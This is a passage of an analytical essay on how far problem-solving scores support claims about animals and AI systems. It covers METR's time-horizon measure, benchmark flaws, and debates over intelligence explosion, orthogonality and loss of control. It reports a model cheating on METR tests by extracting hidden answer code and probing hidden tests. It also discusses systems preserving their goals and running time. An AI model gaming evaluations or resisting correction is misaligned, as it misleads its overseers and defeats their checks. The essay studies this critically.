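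Better evidence would link test scores to something the animals do elsewhere. *Problem-solving skills are predicted by technical innovations in the wild* found such a link in songbirds. Species that solved more problems in captivity also had more new feeding techniques reported by birdwatchers and scientists in the wild, after allowing for how much people had studied each species. Reports of birds merely eating a new kind of food showed no such link. The finding supports a claim about species and technical problems, but it can't be used to predict which individual bird will cope with a new feeder.

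A fuller record would make many of these results easier to interpret. "Opened the dish in 38 of 83 first trials in which it took the free worm" is more informative than "46 per cent", because it leaves out birds that showed no interest. But it doesn't show what the other 45 birds would have done if they had been hungrier. To find that out, an experimenter has to change how hungry the birds are and run the trial again.

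### What counts as solved

The same problem takes a different form with AI models, because a model may direct its effort at something other than the task. The clearest case comes from METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that tests AI models and is known for a measure called the time horizon.

METR starts with software tasks and finds out how long skilled people take to do each one. It then runs a model on the tasks and fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the human time:

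1 ÷ (1 + e^(−slope × log2(horizon ÷ human time)))

The horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes people, at which the curve gives the model a 50 per cent chance of success. If a model has a horizon of two hours and a slope of 0.6, the curve gives it a 77 per cent chance on tasks that take people half an hour and a 23 per cent chance on tasks that take them eight hours. Its chance reaches 80 per cent only on tasks that take people about 24 minutes or less. As eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains, the horizon is not how long the model can keep running. The model may finish in minutes a task that takes people two hours.

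"Half the time" could also describe two different models. Given ten two-hour tasks, one might solve the same five on every attempt and never solve the others, while another might solve all ten on every second attempt. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) separates such cases by reporting a floor, the share of tasks a model solves on every attempt, and a ceiling, the share it solves on at least one. In the paper's example, a model that always solves nine tasks out of ten has a floor and a ceiling of 90 per cent. If it becomes unreliable and solves each of those nine on some of its four attempts but none on all four, its floor drops to 0 and its ceiling stays at 90.

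In June 2026 METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found more cheating than in any other public model it had run in the same harness. By cheating METR means exploiting faults in the test environment, or using methods that the task rules out. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. In others it slipped code into its trial submissions that revealed the hidden tests. METR worked out the horizon in three ways:

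| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated horizon | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | – |

METR doesn't regard any of these as a robust measurement. The top of the middle interval is more than five years of full-time work.

The rows measure different things. Counting cheating as success measures how often the model's work passed the checker, so the thief with the stolen list of codes would score well at opening locks. Counting it as failure, which Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes as METR's normal practice, measures how often the model did the task by permitted means. Most users probably want to know this, but it doesn't distinguish a model that could have done the task honestly but didn't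 from one that couldn't have done it at all.

Harding and Sharadin's procedure points to the middle row, since an attempt to read the answer is not directed at writing the program. But discarding these attempts left METR with no data on several of its most informative long tasks. It may also overstate the model's ability. If the model cheats mostly on tasks it can't do honestly, discarding those attempts removes failures and leaves the successes. To find out what the model would have done without cheating, METR would have to close the loopholes or change the instructions, and test it again. METR believes that the wording of prompts and tasks affects how often models cheat.

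So "solved" needs a stated rule on whether reading hidden tests is allowed, just as it needed one on cutting the Gordian knot. Better description fixes this fault more fully than it fixes the others. METR got all three estimates from the same runs, so a reader who dislikes one rule can use the estimate for another.

Sometimes the scoring rule is clear but the marking doesn't follow it. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems in which automatic tests decide whether a model's repair works. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 of them, chosen because models often failed them. At least 82 of the 138 (59.4 per cent), or about 16 per cent of the whole set, had tests that reject correct solutions. The share among the other 362 could be much lower, because faulty tests make models fail more often.

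The audit also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. Faulty tests lower scores and familiar problems raise them, so a score of 80 per cent might be too low or too high as an estimate of how well a model can repair new software faults. Someone who still has the model's repairs can correct the tests and mark the work again, but this won't show how the model would have done if it hadn't seen the problems.

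Smaller errors of this kind are common. Harding and Sharadin mention that GPT-4 once appeared to get worse at a coding task between two versions, but only the layout of its code had changed, and the marking program could not process the new layout. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) warns that one failed item may come from ambiguous wording, a misread answer or chance variation in the model's output. It therefore requires a pattern of failure across groups of similar items before identifying a weak capability.

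### Problems of a different kind

A solver who is willing to try and whose answers are marked correctly may still fail when the problems change. Harding and Sharadin imagine Kevin, who says he can tell Ming vases from forgeries. If the tester shows him only vases from the Yuan dynasty, his score is evidence about Ming vases to the extent that the two kinds are alike. He might also have memorised the test vases, or be sorting them by condition because the forgeries are in worse condition. Both methods would work on the test, but neither would help him identify a new forgery in good condition.

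BERT, an early language model, scored well on a test of whether one sentence follows from others, but researchers found that three crude shortcuts could explain most of its success. One was to say yes whenever the sentences shared enough words. When the researchers wrote examples on which the shortcuts give the wrong answer, BERT's performance fell.

Narrower tests can help to predict such failures. *Capabilities for Better ML Engineering* (2022) describes an experiment with 100 versions of BERT, trained to tell favourable Amazon reviews from unfavourable ones. The versions differed only in their random starting points and were about equally accurate on the kind of review they were trained on. The researchers also scored each version on eight specific skills. These scores predicted accuracy on other kinds of review better than overall accuracy did, although higher scores on some skills went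 with worse performance elsewhere. The models and the task were simple by present standards, but the method is good because it checks the prediction against problems outside the test.

Benchmark designers often don't check whether a score predicts success on other problems. In 2025 Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models and found recurring weaknesses in how designers define what they are measuring, choose the tasks and score the answers. An accurate score on such a benchmark can still be poor evidence for the capability named in the benchmark's title.

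METR's time horizon faces this difficulty in two ways. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, points out that the estimate of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 had an interval from 5 to 66 hours, because the model had solved some of the hardest tasks and there were few left that it could fail. Longer tasks would narrow the interval, but they wouldn't address Lee's other worry that the tasks are self-contained and easy to check. In real workplaces, the goal may shift halfway through, and colleagues may disagree about whether the result is good.

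*Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) finds that when a benchmark has become too easy for its scores to distinguish models well, transcripts of the attempts still carry information about capability. Judging the transcripts in pairs is the best of the methods it compares. In some fields the information lies in the model's reasoning and its use of tools. This is a good reason to keep full records, but transcripts of easy coding tasks may not show how well a model solves other kinds of problems.

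METR has tried other kinds of problem. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a comparison based on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Contestants had already cut the time from 45 minutes to under two minutes. METR estimated that each further gain of 1 per cent takes people about 16 hours of work, or $2,500. It let six AI models spend up to $10,000 a run. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress, while GPT-5.5 gained about 1 per cent and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5 per cent.

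GPT-5's time horizon was about three hours, and a gain of 1 per cent in the contest takes a person about 16 hours. We would therefore expect GPT-5 to fail more often than not even if the contest were just like METR's software tasks, so its result does not show that the horizon fails to carry over to other kinds of problem. A fair check needs problems of a new kind that take people no longer than METR's tasks.

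METR's latest results, from November 2026, appear in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The new tests include much longer tasks and some that depend on judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report in MIT Technology Review, says that some abilities are still growing exponentially but that models remain weaker at tasks that need judgement than at coding. When METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, its staff found none of the tests useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

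The first of these results depends on who judges, as the mediator's score did, and another organisation might have found a use for one or two of the tests. But METR could learn how the models would do on the new task only by giving it to them, not by describing their coding scores more carefully.

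## What the descriptive concept supports about artificial systems

The best-known predictions about AI concern systems that can't be tested because they don't exist yet. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than any human at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines. He concluded that it could design a machine better than itself, which could design a better one still, leading to an "intelligence explosion".

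Good's argument seems to require a single property, intelligence, that increases from one machine to the next. Some writers have since tried to reason about future AI with more modest concepts, such as skill at a particular kind of task or skill at choosing means to an end.

### Replacing intelligence with G

The philosopher Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, first sets out Good's argument in terms of intelligence. He then allows that there may be no such thing, or no single thing, and replaces it with two capacities, G and H. His candidate for G is programming ability. H is some other capacity that we care about, such as the ability to do science or create weapons. The new argument runs roughly as follows:

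1. We can create a system that has more G than we do.
2. Among the systems that follow, if one has more G than another, the most G it can give a successor is greater by at least the same proportion.
3. A large enough increase in G brings H up to any level one cares to name.
4. So G and H will both rise far above human levels, unless something stops these systems from using their capacities.

Suppose human programmers score 100 for G and can write a program that scores 110. By step 2, that program can write one that scores at least 121, and G passes a hundred times the human level after 49 generations. But if the percentage gain halves with each generation, from 10 to 5 to 2.5 and so on, G levels off at about 121 however many generations there are. The argument therefore depends mainly on step 2, which Chalmers calls a proportionality thesis when he states it for intelligence.

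Step 3 is false for some problems. On a silent lock with a random code, no solver can average fewer than 500.5 tries, however well it programs. Chalmers accepts that H might not rise with G. He doubts, for example, that better designers are happier, but suggests that they might still be better at creating happy systems, which would be enough for a version of the argument.

The exception in step 4 covers disasters, shortages of resources and decisions not to build the next system. Chalmers thinks the most likely obstacle is a lack of motivation, or a motive to prevent the process.

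The phrase "that we care about" makes the choice of H evaluative, although whether H rises with G is a matter of fact. Daniel Dennett objected that any measure of intelligence devised by humans would be distorted by human concerns. In a 2012 reply to commentators, also called *The Singularity*, Chalmers answered that such a measure would at least capture something humans care about, so an explosion in it would matter to them. This explains why people should be interested in the conclusion, but it isn't evidence for steps 1 to 3.

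### What is G?

The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci heard Chalmers present the argument in New York before the article came out. He complained that Chalmers had not specified G, the capacities that were supposed to go with it, or the mathematical relation between them. The article gives the relation but leaves G open because Chalmers wants the argument to cover any capacity that meets the conditions. The argument is valid, but no prediction follows from it until somebody names a capacity and gives evidence that it meets the conditions.

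In his reply, Chalmers describes a parody showing that whether the argument works depends on which capacity it is about. A teacher in one of his audiences asked him to imagine a superteacher, who teaches better than anyone alive. Training teachers is a kind of teaching, so the superteacher could train an even better teacher, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. Chalmers suggests that this argument may fail because a teacher who is 10 per cent better needn't produce pupils who are 10 per cent better, and because human brains have limits. The two arguments have the same form, so anyone who accepts the one about programs but rejects the one about teachers needs evidence that programs differ from teachers in these respects.

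Researchers could collect some of that evidence. METR's contest, in which AI models tried to train a small language model faster, measures skill at one part of building AI, but the small language model doesn't then enter the contest. To test step 2, METR would have to let several contestants build successors, enter those successors in the same contest, and see whether the better builders had proportionately better successors.

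Whether an improvement is proportionate also depends on the scale. Suppose one program writes a second, which writes a third. Random search uses 10 times as many resources as the first program, 100 times as many as the second and 1,000 times as many as the third. If G is measured by these ratios, the second program is ten times as good as the first, and its successor is ten times as good as the first program's successor, so step 2 holds. Search efficiency is the logarithm of the same ratios, so on that scale the programs score 1, 2 and 3. The second program is then twice as good as the first, but its successor is one and a half times as good as the first program's successor, so step 2 fails even though the programs are the same.

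In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, Hutter (2012) describes a scale on which perfect chess has an intelligence of 1, so the score of a program approaching perfect play can't explode. But if we replace each score I with 1 ÷ (1 − I), then 0.9 becomes 10, 0.99 becomes 100 and perfect play becomes infinite. Hutter thinks the original scale is more plausible, since a program that plays almost perfectly is only slightly worse than one that plays perfectly.

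Chalmers knows that rescaling can defeat his argument, so for the version about intelligence he requires a measure that agrees well enough with our intuitive ones. If defenders of G require the same, they are again using the everyday idea of intelligence to check their scale. They could avoid this by choosing units with a meaning of their own, such as the hours of a programmer's work that a program saves. It would then be clear what had doubled when G did, though people might still disagree about how much it mattered.

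Hutter agrees with most of Chalmers's argument but says it "cleverly circumvents" a definition of intelligence. As a result, he says, the argument doesn't show what a society of extremely intelligent beings would be like, or whether anybody would notice the intelligence explosion. If a simulated world and its inhabitants ran a thousand times faster, the inhabitants would notice no change unless they could see outside it, and outsiders might see only noise.

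Chalmers replied that we can probably distinguish greater speed from better methods, and then stipulate which of them counts as an increase in "intelligence". Someone testing problem solving doesn't need the stipulation. If a program runs a thousand times faster but still guesses codes in the same way, she can report that its average number of tries is the same and its computing time has fallen to a thousandth. This describes the program, but doesn't answer Hutter's question about what such a society would be like.

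### Whether the growth would continue

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad grants the idea of general intelligence for the sake of argument, but doubts that it would grow fast enough for long enough to produce a singularity. He begins by saying that the hypothesis is an extraordinary claim and so needs unusually strong evidence. Most of his other reasons for doubt would apply equally to programming ability.

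One reason is that good ideas become harder to find as the easier ones are used up. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than forty approved drugs. By the 2000s, the same amount led to fewer than one. The number of transistors on a chip kept doubling between 1971 and 2014, but research productivity fell by a factor of eighteen, so companies had to spend more money and employ more researchers to keep up.

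Bottlenecks also limit how much a process can speed up. If nine-tenths of a process can go faster and the remaining tenth can't, the whole process can become at most ten times faster. Even if a program could design a chip in a second, somebody would still have to build the factory to make it. Chips also overheat, and transistors can't shrink much below the size of a few atoms.

These doubts concern the rate of growth. Thorstad examines a 2014 model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in which the speed of improvement equals design effort, weighted by its quality, divided by the system's resistance to improvement. If this effort rises in proportion to the system's capacity, growth is exponential when resistance stays constant and linear when resistance rises in proportion to capacity. If resistance is instead inversely proportional to capacity, capacity becomes infinite in a finite time. To argue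 that resistance falls, Bostrom supposed that computers had doubled in capacity every 18 months with roughly constant effort, but Thorstad replies that the effort was far from constant.

His last reason is that performance improves more slowly than hardware. The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. In chess and Go, exponential increases in computing power have produced only linear increases in Elo ratings, which rank players by their results.

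The evidence from chess and Go has the same problem with scales as Chalmers's argument. Elo ratings are logarithmic. Every extra 400 points multiplies a player's odds against a given opponent by ten, so a steady rise in rating is an exponential rise in odds. Thorstad's opponents could offer these odds as the exponentially growing measure of performance he asks them to name, but they would then have to explain why the odds of winning at chess are relevant to designing AI.

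Thorstad's criticism of the evidence for step 2 is stronger. Chalmers had suggested that a relatively small advantage in design ability over an average person allowed Alan Turing to design a computer, where the average person would have designed nothing important. Thorstad objects that this is a single case from the early days of computing, when there were still easy discoveries to make. The example also treats design ability as if it were intelligence, though some of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than he was but much worse at designing computers. Using "design ability" throughout doesn't fix the example, because Turing's machines had no obvious ability to design anything and his own ability may have been far above average.

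None of this shows that programming ability can't amplify itself. Programs that do research could add enough effort to offset the growing difficulty of finding ideas. Whether they would depends on how fast that effort grows compared with how fast ideas get harder to find, and we can't determine that by replacing "intelligence" with G.

### Skill and goals

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, uses "intelligence" for something close to problem solving, namely skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning. He avoids "rationality" because some philosophers include more in it. Derek Parfit, for example, imagined a man who cares about his future pains in the normal way, except those that will fall on a Tuesday. The man would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache on Wednesday. Parfit thought this irrational. Bostrom takes no side, but points out that the man could be an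 excellent planner.

This leads to what Bostrom calls the orthogonality thesis, that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal. A highly intelligent machine's only final goal might be to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. Bostrom allows a few exceptions. A very simple system may not have enough memory for a complicated goal, and a system whose main goal was to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

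The orthogonality thesis resembles the argument that a burglar makes the same number of tries whatever his purpose. But it goes further, because it is about goals the system itself has, whereas a tester can state a goal the system doesn't have. Armstrong's *General Purpose Intelligence* argues for a narrower version, that extremely intelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals could exist in our universe.

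The thesis is also only about what is possible. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* criticizes people for moving from this possibility to a claim about how likely hostile AI is. Estimating that likelihood would require information about how developers train a system and how it behaves when nobody has given it a task, and a high score for opening locks on request provides neither.

Bostrom thinks that we can predict some of a system's subgoals without knowing its final goal. A system with a goal for next year usually has a reason to keep running until then and to stop anyone from changing that goal. A more skilled system is more likely to recognise these reasons, but the prediction also assumes that the system has a lasting goal.

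### Two senses of intelligence in one argument

In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, Müller and Cannon (2021) claim that the standard argument for fearing AI uses "intelligence" in two senses. In their reconstruction, the first premise is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. The second is Bostrom's thesis that any level of intelligence can be combined with any goals. The conclusion is that superintelligent AI could lead to human extinction.

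They find the first premise plausible if intelligence means general intelligence, the kind people have, and the machine has much more of it. They find the second plausible if it means instrumental intelligence, which is skill at reaching a given goal. People can reflect on their goals and change them, so a machine with far more general intelligence could presumably do so too, and might give up counting sand. Instrumental intelligence doesn't include that ability, but it may not be enough to make a system dangerous. Programs already play chess and Go far better than any human, with no information about the world beyond the board. If each premise is true only for a different sense of intelligence, the conclusion doesn't follow.

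The best reply is to use the instrumental sense in both premises and specify how broad the skill must be. The first premise is then that AI could become so good at reaching goals, across so many kinds of problem, that people could not control it. The second is that such a system could have almost any goal.

Müller and Cannon grant that such a system is possible, but they worry that such broad skill would require an understanding of people, including their ethical reflection. It probably would, but a con man may know exactly what his victims think is right and still cheat them. A system could likewise predict the results of ethical reflection without acting on them.

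A system that did reflect on its goals might still keep them. Müller and Cannon are right that people sometimes change their goals on reflection, but the second premise requires only that some possible systems would not. Bostrom gives a reason to expect such systems. A system that judges a proposed change of goals by its present goals will usually find that the change makes it less likely to achieve them.

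The reply makes the argument valid, but the new first premise still needs support. Scores on stated problems can show that a system's skill is broad, but not that people would be unable to control it. That also depends on what the system can access and what precautions people take.

### Capability and power

In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor propose analysing risk in terms of capability and power instead of "intelligence" and "superintelligence". They define power as the ability to change one's environment. Modern humans have much the same brains as prehistoric humans but far more power, because they have more knowledge and better tools.

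On this analysis, people fear that AI systems will become more capable, that greater capability will give the systems more power, and that people will then lose control of them. Narayanan and Kapoor expect capability to keep increasing, but they think people can intervene at the step from capability to power, by limiting what systems can access and monitoring what they do.

The distinction between capability and power is useful to a tester. A program might work out any lock's code from a recording of its clicks, but it can't enter a house unless a robot or a person turns the lock's wheels. How often the program finds the code reflects its capability, and whether it is connected to a robot separately affects its power.

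A system's skills can give it access that nobody intended it to have, as happened when GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in METR's tests. A developer who wants to rely on limits on a system's access therefore has to test whether that system can get around them, and test again when its skills improve.

The OECD's AI Capability Indicators (2025) also describe AI by what it can do, using nine scales that include problem solving, language and social interaction. Each scale has five levels, and the fifth is equivalent to human ability. The OECD placed the systems of late 2024 at level 2 for problem solving. That rating predates every model in the table of ARC-AGI-3 scores, so it is weak evidence of what the systems of 2026 can do.

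Critical thinking has a separate scale, so a high level in problem solving doesn't by definition imply good judgement. The levels are also only ranks. Level 4 is higher than level 2 but not twice as high, so nobody could use such levels to test whether systems improve their successors in proportion to their own G.

### From performance to minds and morals

For the purposes of his argument, Chalmers defines intelligence entirely in terms of behaviour and dispositions to behave. He can therefore set aside Block's objection that a machine could behave intelligently without thinking, since machines with extremely capable behaviour would transform the world either way. But someone who adopts this definition can't treat intelligence in this sense as proof of understanding or consciousness, because the definition doesn't include them.

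Chalmers thinks that a machine with the same internal computational structure as a human brain would have the important internal features of a human mind. A score records only results, not that structure. Someone who believes that consciousness depends on biology could accept every score and still deny that the machine was conscious.

Inferring good values from skill also requires a philosophical premise. Kant held that a fully rational being would be fully moral. If he was right, and if skill at solving problems comes with that kind of rationality, we could expect very skilled machines to be benign. On Hume's view, a system can have any values, however rational it is. Chalmers leans towards Hume but isn't certain. He also suspects that measures of intelligence may correlate less with wisdom than with an ability to calculate.

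Concluding that a system has moral standing, meaning that it matters morally for its own sake, requires a moral premise. Chalmers says that switching off a simulated world of conscious AI systems would be a form of genocide. He also mentions the view that the value of a life depends on its intelligence and complexity. Someone who held that view might think a very capable system had moral standing even if it wasn't conscious, but the system's scores are not evidence that the view is correct.

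The table lists conclusions someone might draw from a system's high score on a stated kind of problem, and the further premises each conclusion needs.

| Conclusion | What it needs besides the score |
|---|---|
| It did better than another system on these problems | The other system's score, with the same tasks, scoring rule and resources, and a known harness for each |
| It will solve new problems of this kind | The new problems and conditions resemble those in the test |
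| It will solve problems of other kinds | Evidence that success on the tested kind predicts success on the others |
| It understands the problems | It still succeeds after changes that defeat memorised answers and shortcuts; if understanding is more than this, an account of what else it involves |
| It is rational | A standard of rationality, and evidence that the system meets it; on some views, the standard also covers which goals to have |
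| It has good judgement | A view of which goals and side effects matter, and evidence that the system takes them into account |
| It will pursue a particular goal | Evidence about its training and about what it does when nobody sets the goal |
| It will try to keep itself running | It has a lasting goal, recognises that running longer would serve it, and has no stronger reason to stop |
| It will start an explosion in some capacity | A meaningful scale for that capacity, evidence of proportionate gains over many generations, and no obstacle that stops them |
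| People will lose control of it | It can gain enough access and resources, its goals conflict with human control, and precautions fail |
| It is conscious | A theory of which behaviour or internal structure goes with consciousness, and evidence that the system has it |
| It has moral standing | A moral premise about which properties give a being moral standing, and evidence that the system has them |
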